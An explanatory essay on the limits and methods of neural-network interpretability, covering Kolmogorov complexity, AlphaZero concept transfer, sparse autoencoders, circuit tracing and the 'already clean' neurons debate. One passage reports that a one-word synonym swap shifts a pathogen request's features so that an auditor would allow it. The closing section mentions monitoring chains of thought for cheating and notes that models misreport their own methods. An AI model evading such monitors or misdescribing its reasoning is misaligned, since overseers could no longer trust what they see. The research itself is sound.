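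The second premise is a theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

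There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1,

and each of them prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that short. With k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, however long the strings are.

The third premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if a trained network is a typical string, as if someone had set its weights by tossing coins. Training leaves regularities in the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network does well on new inputs only to the extent that it has learned some structure in its data, and structure makes compression possible. Engineers can often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and lose little of a network's ability.

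The first premise has a problem too, because a short description may explain nothing. AlphaZero, a chess program made by DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself. A program containing the rules of chess, the training method and the seed for the random numbers would reproduce its weights, if every step ran in exactly the same order. That program would be far shorter than the list of weights, but nobody could learn from reading it why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. This kind of shortening usually fails for a language model, because the training text takes up more space than the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals and no easier to understand.

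### Chaitin's theorem

Even if a network had no short description, it might be impossible to prove this. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed the following:

*Take any consistent formal system F whose axioms a program could list and which includes enough arithmetic. There is a number L such that F cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x.*

The proof uses a program that searches all the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. Suppose the program needs 10,000 bits for the rules of F and the search, and 14 more to write down L = 10,100. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,014 bits would have printed a string that F had proved to need more than 10,100. Each step of the program's run can be checked in F, so F would also prove that the program prints the string, which would be a contradiction.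 So if F is consistent, the search never succeeds.

In ordinary text, 10,100 bits is about 200 words. For the standard axioms of mathematics, L is probably no more than a few pages, so nobody can prove from them that the weights of a particular network need a longer description than that. Someone who tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results can still be almost certain, by the counting argument, that no short program prints them.

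Chaitin's theorem does not rule out showing that a network is inexplicable. The theorem is about programs that reproduce the weights exactly, which an explanation does not have to do. It also ignores running time, so a program that takes longer than the age of the universe still counts as a description. The theorem does not apply if we ask whether any program of at most 20,000 bits prints the weights within a trillion steps, because running every such program for a trillion steps would answer the question. There are about 2^20,001 of them, so the obstacle is only practical, although it is enormous.

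No theorem therefore rules out the claim that a network is beyond human understanding, and none proves it either, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an explanation that a person can follow. A good explanation of the network would refute the claim.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for thinking that networks may have no short account. He studied rows of cells, each black or white, that change by a fixed rule. In the one he calls Rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell leads to these rows:

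1

111

11001

1101111

The middle cells begin 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue with no visible pattern. Nobody knows a way to find the millionth that is much quicker than working through the rows before it. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. In 2024 he argued that training builds a neural network out of whatever pieces of irreducible computation happen to fit together, much as someone might build a wall from irregular stones. If he is right, the network works, but there may be no explanation of how it works that a person would recognise.

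Irreducibility rules out shortcuts to a result, but nobody needs a shortcut to a language model's next token, because the model produces it in a fraction of a second. Explaining why the model produced that token is a separate problem. Nobody has proved that even Rule 30 is irreducible, let alone a language model, and Wolfram accepts that irreducible processes contain pockets of regularity. Researchers found one such regularity when they discovered that a model reached "Austin" by way of Texas. Other parts of the same model may have few or no such regularities, and we can't tell from Wolfram's argument how large those parts are.

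### Several explanations that all fit

Two researchers may find different short explanations of the same network. For example, the bank's two-neuron network compares Anna's answer about her job with her employer's. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. If neither answer is yes, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If only one is yes, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If both are yes, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1.

The researcher might say that the network does logic, where h₁ means "at least one yes", h₂ means "both yes", and the output means "at least one yes, but not both". Her colleague might say that the network counts the yeses in h₁ and subtracts 2 if there are two. Both explanations give the right output in all four cases.

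Researchers found far more rival explanations when they tested slightly larger networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to carry out the same comparison, known as XOR. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was small enough for them to test every circuit by running it without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Each neuron in a circuit could be read as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and there were on average about 536 consistent ways to assign these steps to a circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

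Working in the other direction, the researchers also wrote down two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each formula, even when the neurons' values were changed. They found 159 matches, some for each formula.

In a larger set of networks, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when a network was trained on several tasks at once (up to four), perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This is slightly encouraging, since language models learn far more tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

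The argument that humans cannot understand a network rests on these results and on the premise that understanding why a network gave an answer requires knowing the one true explanation. If thousands of explanations fit equally well, nobody can know which is true.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people change it, and to accept any explanation that does both. Physicists treat classical mechanics this way, using either Lagrange's formulation or Hamilton's, which describe the same motion in different terms. They also work with rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. This reply is fine as long as the competing explanations agree on every case of interest, but two circuits that agree on the inputs tested may differ on others.

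A stricter test could also help to choose between explanations. If an engineer sets h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0 in the bank's network, a combination that never occurs by itself, the output is 2. The colleague who says that the network counts can predict this, but the researcher who says that it does logic cannot, because that explanation does not distinguish h₁ = 2 from h₁ = 1. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, which would rule out many rivals. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different one merely for using one more neuron.

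Many of the rival explanations may also be parts of one larger explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little in common can produce the same behaviour, because different sets of connections add up to nearly the same total and the model needs only to clear a threshold. Suppose that ten neurons each add 1 in favour of "Austin", and that the model answers "Austin" if the total is at least 5. Any five of the neurons are then enough, which gives 252 smallest circuits. Some pairs of these circuits share no neurons. But they are rival explanations only if a researcher insists on finding a smallest circuit. She can instead explain the behaviour in one sentence, by saying that all ten neurons push towards "Austin" and any five are enough.

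Recent work is mixed on whether explanations of language models are unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that they are still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports experiments where circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, which suggests that the differences did not matter much. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of small groups of neurons and finds that alternative explanations are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

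This is a reason to doubt that there is always a single correct explanation of how a network works, but it does not make networks incomprehensible. Where no single correct explanation exists, its absence is not a gap in human knowledge.

### Concepts that people cannot acquire

The previous arguments concern the length and number of explanations. Another worry is that an explanation might require ideas that humans can't grasp. In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He pointed out that a rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Human minds are also products of biology, so they presumably have limits too.

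In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He thought consciousness has a natural explanation that human beings are closed to. Cognitive closure is stronger than not having a concept yet. Julius Caesar had no concept of tungsten, but he wasn't closed to it, because a good teacher could have explained it to him.

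Applying this to AI requires the further premise that training selects concepts because they work, whether or not people could learn them. A network might then depend on a concept that humans cannot grasp. This premise is less plausible for language models than for AlphaZero, because language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with animals because a rat cannot even ask about prime numbers, whereas people understand the questions that are supposed to be too hard for them. That difference is real, but understanding a question does not guarantee understanding the answer. A better reply to McGinn may be that people extend their minds with writing, mathematics and computers. For example, mathematicians prove theorems about 300-dimensional spaces, which nobody can picture.

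Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. In its strong form, their "principle of explanatory optimism" is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems. The weak form covers only most of their important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory aids and good teaching to reach this understanding.

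They call the principle a conjecture and offer no argument for it, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true. They do suggest that, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory, any sufficiently capable mind may be able to understand any other. But a person could imitate a calculation by working through every multiplication by hand and still not understand it. The principle also applies only to minds within "some explanatory complexity class", and nobody can test it yet because these classes have not been defined.

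### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers can at least check whether people can learn particular concepts from a network. AlphaZero is a good test case because it plays better than any human and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that many of its internal patterns correspond to concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts people do not have.

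Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each position. They then looked for a direction v in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly the activations point in the direction v. If the inequality holds all along the line, v may represent a concept that made the preferred line attractive (or, with the inequality reversed, a danger that AlphaZero was avoiding).

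Most of the candidate concepts were useless because they were already familiar or fitted only one position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could describe them as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained after both steps.

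Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
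| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

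The players in the study improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes an unsuccessful lesson on a concept that involves playing for space while a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards.

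The published paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The improvement is still larger than luck would normally produce, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues admit that the lessons may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway. The researchers' descriptions of the concepts are tentative, so a grandmaster may have learned to find AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to state the idea behind them.

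The study gives some support to the view that people can learn things from a network that no person knew before. It can't show that alien concepts are rare, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. Any concept too hard to teach would have dropped out before a grandmaster saw it.

### Accuracy and comprehensibility

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to humans. He reasons, roughly, that a completely accurate explanation must include everything that affected the decision, which in a large network is far too much for a person to take in. A comprehensible explanation must therefore leave things out, so it can't be completely accurate.

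This is valid, but by the same standard nobody understands why a kettle boils, because no one can list what each water molecule does. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and it can be inaccurate by a small, known amount, like the school formula mgh for the energy needed to lift something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on their purpose. A guarantee of safety might need a very precise explanation, while a rough one could be enough to steer a model away from a topic.

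The value of a short explanation depends on how much accuracy it loses. If an answer depends on a list of influences, each half as strong as the one before, the first ten make up 99.9% of the total, and an explanation that mentions only those ten is excellent. If the answer depends instead on a million equal influences, ten of them make up 0.001%, and the explanation is worthless unless somebody finds a pattern in the million. Yampolskiy does not say in his argument which case is more common, or whether the second becomes more common as networks grow.

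Some sceptics think that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless to people. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher, describes this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He replies that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He says they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists do not seem discouraged.

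Potts's comparison with biology is helpful, because researchers have far better access to a network than any biologist has to a mouse. But a system can be closed, deterministic and designed without being comprehensible. Rule 30 is all three, and nobody has found a pattern in its middle cells. Besides, nobody designed a network's weights. Potts concedes that present methods may not be good enough and treats the sceptics' view as a call to find better ones. That is a sensible response to an unknown, but it doesn't guarantee that better methods exist.

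### Explanations that only another AI can check

Suppose an AI correctly explains a network's behavior in a billion steps. No person can read the explanation, but a second AI checks it and reports that it is right. Whether people would then know why the network behaves as it does depends partly on the second AI.

Mathematicians have faced a version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept it. Others later confirmed the result with a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. The core of such a program is short enough for a person to read, so people have good reason to believe the theorem even though no one has followed every case.

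If the checker is a large neural network, people cannot inspect its reasoning in this way. They can trust it only for outside reasons, such as its record on explanations people have checked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the same about any prediction without an explanation, which they compare to an oracle's prophecy. A good record can justify belief, as it does when a patient believes a doctor. But the record covers only explanations short enough for people to check, and the billion-step explanation is too long for that.

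Even with a perfect checker, people would know only *that* the explanation is correct. A patient does not come to understand her illness just because a reliable doctor tells her that some biochemical account of it is true. In medicine, somebody else usually does understand it, and in large scientific projects at least one member of the team understands each part. If only machines could follow an explanation, no person would understand any part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear that people could end up "living in a world built by knowledge that no human understands".

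People can reasonably be said to know that such an explanation exists and to be able to use its results, but not to have the explanation itself. A person who cannot follow a billion steps can still ask the AI for a summary of one part, use the summary to predict what the network will do on a new input, and run the network to check. If many of her predictions came true, she would have evidence for the summary without having to trust the AI or the network, and she would understand at least that part of the network herself.

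## What researchers have managed to read inside neural networks

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how one small trained transformer adds whole numbers. The task was simple, but nobody had told the network how to do it, and few people would have guessed the method it learned.

### A network that adds by going round circles

The network added modulo 113, so its numbers went back to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the right answer was 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right and nearly all the others wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the examples. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too.

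To find out what had changed, they looked at the numbers the network used to represent each input. As the input went from 0 to 112, these numbers rose and fell in waves. The network had in effect placed the inputs around a circle. It gave each input a an angle wa and stored the cosine and sine of that angle. If w = 2π/113, the 113 inputs go exactly once round the circle, and adding two inputs means adding their angles. The network did this with an identity from school trigonometry:

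cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

For a = 50 and b = 80, the left side is

(−0.9354)(−0.2611) − (0.3536)(−0.9653) ≈ 0.586,

which is also the cosine of 17w. The angle for 130 is one full turn more than the angle for 17, so the network never has to subtract 113.

In the last step, the network gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. But on a single circle, 18 would score 0.998, too close to the 1 scored by the right answer, 17. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the inputs go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

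Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its errors rose sharply when they removed any of the five circles from its calculation, but not when they removed waves of other frequencies. They also found that the circles formed gradually while the network still failed on new sums, so the improvement that looked sudden from outside had been under way for a long time.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks add differently. These networks also put the inputs on circles, but they average the two points instead of adding the angles. The average lies halfway along the straight line between the points, and its first coordinate is

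(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a + b)/2) × cos(w(a − b)/2).

The first factor depends on a + b, which the network needs. The second shrinks towards zero when the points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. A network that uses this method should be less confident about such pairs, which helped the researchers tell the two methods apart. Small changes in a network's design determined which method it learned.

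The two networks reach the same answers in different ways, which is a different problem from having several explanations that all fit one network. Someone who has fully explained one network still has to check the next, even if it has the same task.

### Neurons that mix concepts

Addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers knew what the network was for and could list every input. A language model does thousands of things, and the obvious first step is to find out what each neuron responds to. Barez and colleagues write that around 2015 researchers did this by hand for networks that process text, and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

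Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent by web browsers, and Korean text. Researchers who see that this neuron is active learn little about what the model is doing.

The leading explanation has been superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied tiny networks that have to store more features than they have neurons. Suppose that a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text mentions Dallas, dogs or decimals. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

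Dallas (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87), decimals (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces any negative total with 0. If the text mentions only Dallas, the network stores (1, 0). The readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If the text mentions both Dallas and dogs, the network stores (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1.

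Superposition is therefore worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to represent five features using only two numbers. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Someone who watched only the first of the two numbers would see it change for Dallas, dogs and decimals, and would call it polysemantic. Knowing the three directions would clear up the confusion.

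### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. They do this with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds h from f:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁), h ≈ W₂f + b₂.

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and φ is a function such as max(0, z). Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding h badly and for using many features at once. In the example above, it could learn to turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which means "Dallas and nothing else". A program can then label each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

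The method worked well at first. In 2024 Anthropic used it to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers made that feature very active, the model kept mentioning the bridge and even wrote that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the disappointment that followed. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. Using features for practical jobs, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem is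 especially awkward because such a feature may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual overall scores often don't distinguish the features found there from those found in trained networks. Some features in trained networks clearly come from learning, so this is mainly a reason to distrust the scores.

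Potts has defended interpretability research against its sceptics, but he mocks this branch of it in the comic verses of *Methodological disaster zone*. He writes that its followers "scale back the claim, change the name", and he expects methods that test causes to win.

### Tracing a circuit

An autoencoder shows which features are active but not how one feature leads to the next. To study that, researchers use a transcoder, which approximates a layer's output from its input using a small number of features. After replacing the model's layers with transcoders, they can trace how strongly each feature affects later ones.

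Anthropic published the best-known results of this method, circuit tracing, in March 2025. They include the step from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which the researchers checked by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had probably learned that description from text written by people, and learned separately how to add.

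The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is hard to interpret because they chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying themselves. A single short prompt could take hours of work. Even a good trace explains only part of one answer, because the method does not explain why the model's attention moved information from one token to another, and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as an unexplained error.

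Barez and colleagues also survey methods that try to turn activations straight into words. The simplest treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, which gives a probability for every token. In a case like the one about Dallas, "Texas" might be among the most probable tokens even though the model never writes it. Researchers have also trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. This could save a lot of time, but a model trained on human text may produce an explanation that sounds sensible whether or not it is true, so someone still has to check it by changing the activations.

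### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that much of this work started from a mistake. He says most neurons in large networks are understandable as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. He is partly disputing his own earlier work, since in 2020 he helped to write the article that made the best-known polysemantic neuron famous.

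That neuron is in InceptionV1, an image model that Google made in 2014, and it responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect both, and that they share a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train to the list and says that round shapes suppress the neuron.

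A theme chosen after the fact is weak evidence of what a neuron detects, since a clever person may be able to find something in common between any two things. Dean Ball's sympathetic essay in Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, unintentionally strengthens that concern. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and then suggests that it detects things made in Italy. A theme becomes better evidence if it predicts which new pictures will activate the neuron. Cammarata's "V shape" reading has passed at least a small test of this kind, because it would lead one to expect a pool table, which "cats and cars" would not.

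He calls his broader explanation for why neurons look mixed "recursive generalization". A neuron begins with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words. On this view, people often call a neuron polysemantic because they have not yet found the connection between the patterns it detects. Humphreys similarly defined opacity relative to a knower.

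Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged. If other researchers can reproduce this, it may be the most useful result in the essay, because developers could then make a network easier to read without making it smaller or less capable. But the improved network is a different network, so it cannot by itself explain every odd neuron in the original.

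In 2023, a project at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of the neurons got an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

| Model and year | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half the variation | 1.7% of all neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of a sample of 500 |
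| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of poles audited |

With a sample of 500 neurons, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about two percentage points, so chance in the choice of neurons cannot explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%. But the criterion changed too, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A neuron can have one main meaning and still vary in ways that a short description misses.

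Qwen3-32B is a newer and much larger language model. Its neurons can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and the audit counts each direction, or pole, separately. In the audit, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2–4%. If the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs may differ. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of weights, but the companion paper with the details has yet to appear.

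### What the critics say

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

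Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that a person may know some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that it does nothing more. The article illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but combinations of neurons do matter. In the bank's two-neuron network, h₁ means "at least one yes" and h₂ means "both yes", but one also has to know that the output is h₁ − 2h₂ to see that the network compares two answers. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and even more groups of three.

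*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two harsher opinions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are so far apart that they probably measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function he can name, while Hilton is talking about how the model works. Someone could know the main function of every neuron and still have trouble understanding how the model works.

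Cammarata answers the problem of combinations by comparing a network to a crossword, in which every solved clue narrows down the others. He expects AI agents to do much of the work. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what researchers need, but calls this last step of his argument "highly speculative".

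Goodfire sells interpretability and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it benefits if people believe the problem is tractable. The results also haven't been peer reviewed yet. Still, Cammarata has given good reasons to think that some famous examples of disorder were partly failures of imagination. The larger claim would have better support if someone could use his labels and the connections between neurons to correctly predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Critics would then find it much harder to call the essay a hunch.

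### One synonym

A more immediate difficulty is that explanations based on autoencoders and transcoders may describe those replacements better than the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open language models. They took a sentence, noted the 20 most active features, replaced one word with a synonym and checked the top 20 again.

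In the main example, the original wording of a request activates features about growing a disease-causing microbe. After a small change, the strongest features concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the first request and allow the second.

They measured the overlap between two sets of features, A and B, by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

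J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If 16 of the top 20 features stay the same, four have dropped out and four new ones have come in, so the overlap is J = 16/24 ≈ 0.67. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap at the worst layer fell to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and on whether the features came from an autoencoder or a transcoder. This means that between about 8 and 16 of the top 20 features remained. GPT-2 had both the lowest overlap, with its autoencoder, and the highest, with its transcoder. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap at the worst layer was between 0.05 and 0.38.

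Ladner and Althoff were looking for damaging changes, so a typical synonym may do less harm than the ones they found, though a more thorough search might find worse ones. Dictionary synonyms are also seldom exact. "Culture" has several meanings, and a synonym for one of them can change the sense of a sentence that uses another.

They add the caveat that in 21% of the one-word changes, the model's most likely next token changed too. In those cases the model had reacted to the new wording, so a faithful explanation should also change. It would be more worrying if the features changed just as much in the other 79%, although even there the model may have reached the same token through a different computation.

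To separate the two possibilities, Ladner and Althoff used a program that proves properties of networks. They calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the replacement's output could be from the output of the layer it imitates, for every wording within a certain range. For GPT-2, the limit grew in later layers. Overestimates by the program could not fully explain this, since they also found actual inputs that produced increasingly large errors in those layers. They think the replacements for the later layers may be too inaccurate to interpret.

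Ladner and Althoff then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders with such errors in mind, which reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used fewer features at a time, about 14 on average instead of about 73, so a person would have less to read. But the top features were hardly more stable than before. Across every wording in the range, they could guarantee survival for only two or three of the original 20. They reasonably suspect that GPT-2 itself is the unstable part, now that the autoencoder follows it more closely.

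None of this refutes Cammarata, who also objects to studying a replacement instead of the original, and it might even support his view. But if swapping in a synonym changes GPT-2's own calculations a lot, its neurons may change just as much as the features do. Somebody should repeat the experiment on the neurons to find out.

### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

How discouraging these results are depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand completely how a model works, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims to use whatever understanding is available to improve safety.

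Nanda began with the ambitious aim, and his work on addition came close to achieving it for one small network. By July 2025 he thought the most ambitious version was probably unachievable for advanced models. In an interview with Wiblin he described a more modest hope, that researchers could pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other methods. Researchers could still miss nearly one concept in five. The approach would help a lot in finding common faults but much less in finding a rare hidden trigger, which could be among the missed concepts.

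A researcher who wants to detect dishonest answers may not need to explain the model. She could record its activations for a thousand honest answers and a thousand dishonest ones, find a direction in which the two sets differ, and check new answers against it. The method takes little compute, and its success is easy to measure. But the two sets may also differ in some other way. If the dishonest answers were longer, for example, the direction may track length instead of dishonesty.

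Experts disagree about whether the ambitious aim is possible even in the long run. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said in October 2024 that he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might get some interesting clues, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*. He put more hope in systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret. Two years later he was a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes the remaining gaps as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. He may have changed his mind, or he may not agree with everything in the survey.

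The survey's wording seems to describe the evidence fairly, because nobody has identified a barrier that would stop all further progress. The known complexity results mostly concern the worst case. But the most complete success so far is with a network that has one layer and performs one task. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who helped to found the field, as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Nobody can tell from the solved cases how much of the rest is like them.

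### Reading what a model writes

An easier way to follow some models is to read the chain of thought they write before answering. A person or another AI system can search the text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works best on long problems, because a model can do only so much calculation for each token and has to write down intermediate results to use later. On a short problem it can do everything internally, as the Claude model did with 36 + 59, and what it writes about its method may be wrong.

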